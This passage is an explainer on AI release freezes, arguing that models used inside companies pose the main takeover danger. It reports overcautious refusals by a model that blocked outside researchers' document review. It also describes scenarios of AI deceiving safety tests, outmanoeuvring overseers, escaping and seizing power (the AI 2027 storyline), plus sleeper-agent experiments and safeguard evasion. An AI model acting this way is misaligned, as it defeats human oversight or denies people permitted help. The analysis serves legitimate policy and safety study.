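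After a reader proposed the treaties as a counterexample, Heninger looked at the total tonnage of the great powers' navies. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other powers. However, the data were unreliable because they mixed warships with supply vessels, and some figures appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also thinks a navy's tonnage mostly reflects how much its government chooses to spend in a given international situation, so better data might not settle the question.

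## The argument that the main danger lies in models kept inside companies

Some people who study AI risk worry less about the jump at the end of a release freeze than about what unreleased models do during it, because a developer can use a working model to build the next one without releasing it. The UHF channels that American engineers opened up during the television freeze, by contrast, were of little use until stations could broadcast on them.

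The post *Beware delaying public deployment* makes this case most directly. It appeared around the start of July 2026, while the White House was still restricting GPT-5.6. Reletter's listing for *AI Futures Research Notes* names Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, both of the AI Futures Project, as the blog's authors. The post presents one person's views, so one of the two probably wrote it.

### Why a check at release may come too late

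AI Futures Notes considers two kinds of takeover, one by an AI with goals that no human shares and one by an AI acting for a single person or small group. Either would come about through a loop with two steps:

1. A company uses a model internally for AI research, and the model helps to build a stronger successor.
2. The company releases the successor. If the successor is able to take over and wants to, it does. Otherwise the company puts it to work on research, and the loop starts again.

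The author thinks a safety check at release comes too late, even though the disaster happens in step 2, because the successor's goals depend on the model that built it. If a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from what its developers intended) does all of a company's AI research, the check at release has to stop a superhuman AI that may be good at passing checks. The AI could behave well in tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Companies and governments in a race would badly want its abilities. Even if they all refused to release it, it might escape, or a thief might copy it and use it.

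The author tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. In a footnote, the author goes further and says that once models can nearly automate AI research, companies should release each one *before* using it for that research. Models would then do lower-stakes work first, which reverses the usual order, and no backlog of unreleased models could form among those that do AI research.

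A release freeze does almost the opposite, since it blocks step 2 and leaves step 1 alone. By this argument, it gives little protection against takeover. It also removes some benefits of release, such as informing the public about what AI can do and giving outside safety researchers strong models to work with. The author thinks a limited release to selected partners would lose most of those benefits too.

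One reader replied that the real lesson is to delay development and internal use. Another asked why the post concentrates on takeover by released models, when models inside the company seem much more dangerous. The author accepts that an AI would need more capability to take over from inside a company than after a typical release. Keeping a dangerous model in-house is therefore somewhat safer than releasing it, at least until its successors are capable enough to take over from inside.

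Unreleased models pose dangers other than takeover. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a powerful AI model can do harm before release if someone steals it or an employee misuses it, so testing before release suits it less well than products such as medical devices, which mostly do harm after people start using them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) adds that a rival who wants to reach the frontier by theft has to steal a model before its release. It also mentions that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A freeze would make stealing an unreleased model more valuable. At the end of the twelve-month freeze in the worked example, a thief who took the newest internal model would be 15 months ahead of the public.

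Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview gives the argument some support. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents of misbehaviour involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved". A check of only the final version would have missed most of these incidents. Anthropic did run its 24-hour alignment check before wide internal use, which is when the post's argument suggests running one.

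However, rules for internal use can be easy to overlook. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic's policy required it to publish an analysis within 30 days of some internal deployments, and that it failed to. If the 30 days began on February 24, when staff got the model, the deadline was March 26, twelve days before Anthropic announced Mythos.

### The AI 2027 scenario

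The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, follows an invented company called OpenBrain that keeps its best model for its own research. In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that the new model, Agent-2, might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The company cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but its real reason is that it wants to concentrate on AI research, which Agent-2 makes three times as fast. Few people outside the company know what Agent-2 can do, apart from a few dozen American officials and the Chinese spies who steal it in February.

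By March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped build Agent-3. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Even so, research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because other parts of the work hold it back. Since OpenBrain plans to keep Agent-3 in-house, its safety team worries less about misuse and more about the model's goals. As training continues, the team catches Agent-3 lying less often, but can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

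In late 2027, Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. In the worse of the scenario's two endings, its descendants kill almost everyone in 2030.

A release freeze in January 2027 would have changed little in this story, because OpenBrain had no plans to release Agent-2. The freeze might even have helped OpenBrain by giving it a respectable reason to keep its models to itself. To change the outcome, someone would have had to limit what Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 did inside the company.

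A detailed scenario can show that the steps of an argument fit together, but not that they are likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about the scenario, Lifland says the team tried to get the most important points right and then had to fill in details that were each unlikely. He recalls giving the AIs' eventual goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from more than 100 people, which probably made the story more realistic. But the writers assumed that a misaligned model could pass its goals on to its successor, so the story can't be evidence that it would. The scenario is a useful illustration of the post's argument, but it isn't independent support because both come from the same group.

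The exercise's writers spent a while looking for a good ending that didn't rely on solving alignment during a slowdown of two or three months, but according to AXRP, they couldn't find one with realistic politics.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it, but AI Futures Project later put the real lead among top American companies at zero to two months. *Thoughts on AI 2027* had already criticised the idea of a single front-runner, partly because researchers move between companies and take ideas with them. OpenBrain can withhold Agent-2 because it has no close rival. Without a freeze, a real company that did the same would soon lose customers. A freeze would make the world more like the scenario in that respect, because the company's rivals couldn't release anything either.

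The scenario's dates also matter less than its order of events. Lifland said in the interview that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI better than top experts at almost everything had moved from 2028 to 2030. But in November 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply, saying that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

### Secrecy and outside access

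An extreme version of the worry is that a company could go through an intelligence explosion without the public knowing. It might be able to keep this secret despite having hundreds of employees who would know, investors who want to see new products, and a giant data centre that it cannot hide. As AI does more of the research, fewer people need to know about it, and AI workers are easier to keep quiet because the company can monitor everything they write and erase their memories. The company can keep selling older models to bring in revenue, and a data centre full of research agents looks the same from outside as one that serves customers. An employee who raised the alarm might sound like another person hyping AI.

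Complete secrecy seems somewhat unlikely, because so many spies, rivals and investors would be looking for signs. More plausibly, outsiders would know that AI is speeding up research but have no idea how much. A release freeze would make that more likely, because nobody would wonder why a company had stopped launching models.

*Model access for third-parties*, a post from late June 2026, is about a less dramatic problem, the gap between the models that AI company staff can use and those available to outside safety researchers and auditors. Its author lists five causes, from most to least serious:

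- Companies may never release their best models, or may give them only to partners such as the military.
- They may release models months after their own staff get them.
- Safeguards may block outsiders' work but not insiders'.
- High prices or usage limits may stop outsiders from running a model at the same scale.
- Insiders may be able to train a model further for their own tasks, while outsiders can't.

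The author expects public models to be three to six months behind the best internal ones, and uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much that lag would disadvantage outsiders. The table shows how many times faster software research goes with AI, and the insiders' advantage calculated from those figures.

| Date in the forecast | Newest internal model | Model 3 months older | Model 6 months older | Insiders' advantage |
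| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times | 9 to 25 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times | 20 to 190 times |

These numbers are very speculative, and the author thinks they overstate the gap, because outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less than software research. The exact values matter less than the pattern, which is that a delay that is only an inconvenience now could leave outsiders almost irrelevant during an intelligence explosion. If a one-year freeze ended in May 2029, outsiders could be 15 months behind, with models that made them less than three times as fast.

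So far, non-release has been less of a problem than the post's author feared. The author gave roughly a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last that almost anyone could buy, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. Safeguards may deserve a higher place on the list. The author hadn't seen outside safety researchers complain about them, but several people did in the comments. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for research on controlling untrustworthy AIs. Another, who works on strategy at Forethought, reported that Fable 5 fairly often refused to help review documents. Special access was also uneven. For its evaluation, METR had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, while Apollo Research, which also tests models, had no version of Fable 5 without the restrictions on AI research.

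### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers whether companies would release models that can significantly speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry or nonprofit organisations. The team recruited people through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, and deliberately sought dissenters.

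Twenty of the 25 answered the question clearly. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected public release. The other six gave more complicated answers, for example that it would depend on the company. (The paper's abstract gives a different figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected companies or governments to reserve advanced models increasingly for their own use.)

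The most common argument for keeping models internal, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling them would help competitors. Another, raised in 10, was that computing power is scarce. One participant thought that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling the capacity to customers makes little sense. Participants in 10 interviews mentioned the need for revenue and investment as a reason to release models. A startup founder said that companies that have to raise another $20 billion every year can't easily hold a model back.

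The study is better evidence about the reasons than about the percentages. The sample was small and not random, people who think a lot about automated AI research were more likely to be in it, and Claude sorted the answers into categories. The interviews also took place before the releases of 2026, which now provide a partial test. Judging by METR's assessment, Anthropic's models probably already speed up its research significantly, and Anthropic still sells them, though with safeguards meant to limit their use for frontier AI research. So the six participants who gave complicated answers may turn out to be the most accurate.

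### The case for withholding models

The strongest reason to delay a release is that some people would use the model to do harm. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes Mythos Preview's limited release as meant to let defenders get ahead before less responsible developers had similar capabilities. Delaney and Acharya call the time between internal use and public release an "adaptation buffer", which society can use to prepare. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker also favoured giving defenders a head start. People can accept this argument without believing in AI takeover, and the harm that a delay is meant to prevent could happen within weeks of a release.

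AI Futures Notes concedes much of this. It considers delay good for limiting misuse in the near term, of unclear value over roughly one to five years, and probably bad in the long term. The type of misuse also matters. Biological weapons are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a public model can refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering defenders much. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers make many of the same requests.

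The author even accepts that the best way to limit misuse might be to keep public models permanently well behind internal ones, so that defenders always have a large advantage. Companies would have to give up a lot of money and stick to the plan for years. If they abandoned it partway, for example by ending a release freeze all at once, the public would get the jump in capability after all.

Other critics reject the misuse case more firmly. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, argues that shutting off access to the strongest models mainly shows who is in control. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* likewise warns that restrictions concentrate control over AI. But Mozilla, where Krikorian is chief technology officer, used Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox while the public still couldn't use it. This is good evidence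 for giving defenders strong models, but it supports a limited release at least as well as a public one.

A second reason to withhold models is to avoid helping rivals, who could use a released model for their own AI research or copy it through distillation. The post's author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release, because it would bring dangerous AI sooner and leave the leader less room for caution. The author still guesses that the benefits of release are larger, and suggests that safeguards could block customers from doing frontier AI research. But the same safeguards can also block outside safety researchers, as the complaints about Fable 5 show. Unless companies can tell safety researchers from rivals, they have to either obstruct some safety research or risk helping rivals.

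Delaying release could also be a first step towards slowing AI as a whole. The post's author thinks this is very possible and asks only that people with this aim admit it, at least to themselves. A reader commenting on *Model access for third parties* calls closing off public access a step in the right direction for an eventual pause, but agrees that safety organisations should keep their access. Astra is the best example so far, because OpenAI slowed the model's development and some internal work as well as its release. By contrast, Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos Preview throughout its delay.

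Bostrom (2026) also places the pause late. Under many assumptions about risk and the benefits to people now alive, the best course in his models is to move quickly to AGI (AI about as capable as people across the board) and then pause briefly before full deployment. This conflicts with the post if the AI spends the pause designing its successor, because step 1 of the loop then continues and only deployment stops. If developers instead spend the pause testing the AI and making it safe, step 1 stops too. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

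### What evidence would decide between the views

Much of the disagreement is about how much more *unreleased* models speed up AI research than the best public ones do. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers the effect of all AI, including models anyone can buy. A company could measure the difference by giving some research teams its newest internal model and others its best public one, then comparing their progress. The post's argument would be much stronger if the difference were large and growing. If it were small, a freeze would do little to speed up the loop, and the main concern would again be the jump when the freeze ends.

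It is also unclear whether a model's goals pass to the models it helps to build. Researchers have deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well in safety tests but misbehave when a particular trigger appears. They could have a model with a known flaw of this kind do most of the work of training a successor, then check whether the flaw survives and whether an ordinary release test finds it. The case for moving checks earlier would be weaker if the flaw usually disappeared, but if it survived and the test didn't detect it, that would be strong evidence that checking models only at release isn't enough.

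The best evidence on misuse would be a record of the harm that followed public, limited and open-weight releases. The post's author judged that models at the level of Mythos posed little risk of global catastrophe, and nothing since has contradicted that. But Anthropic kept its safeguards on the public version, so 2026 didn't test what would have happened without them. The spread of GLM-5.3 is a better test, because attackers can easily get past its safeguards. If serious attacks rise in the months after its release, especially against organisations that had no early access to strong models, the case for giving defenders more time will look stronger.
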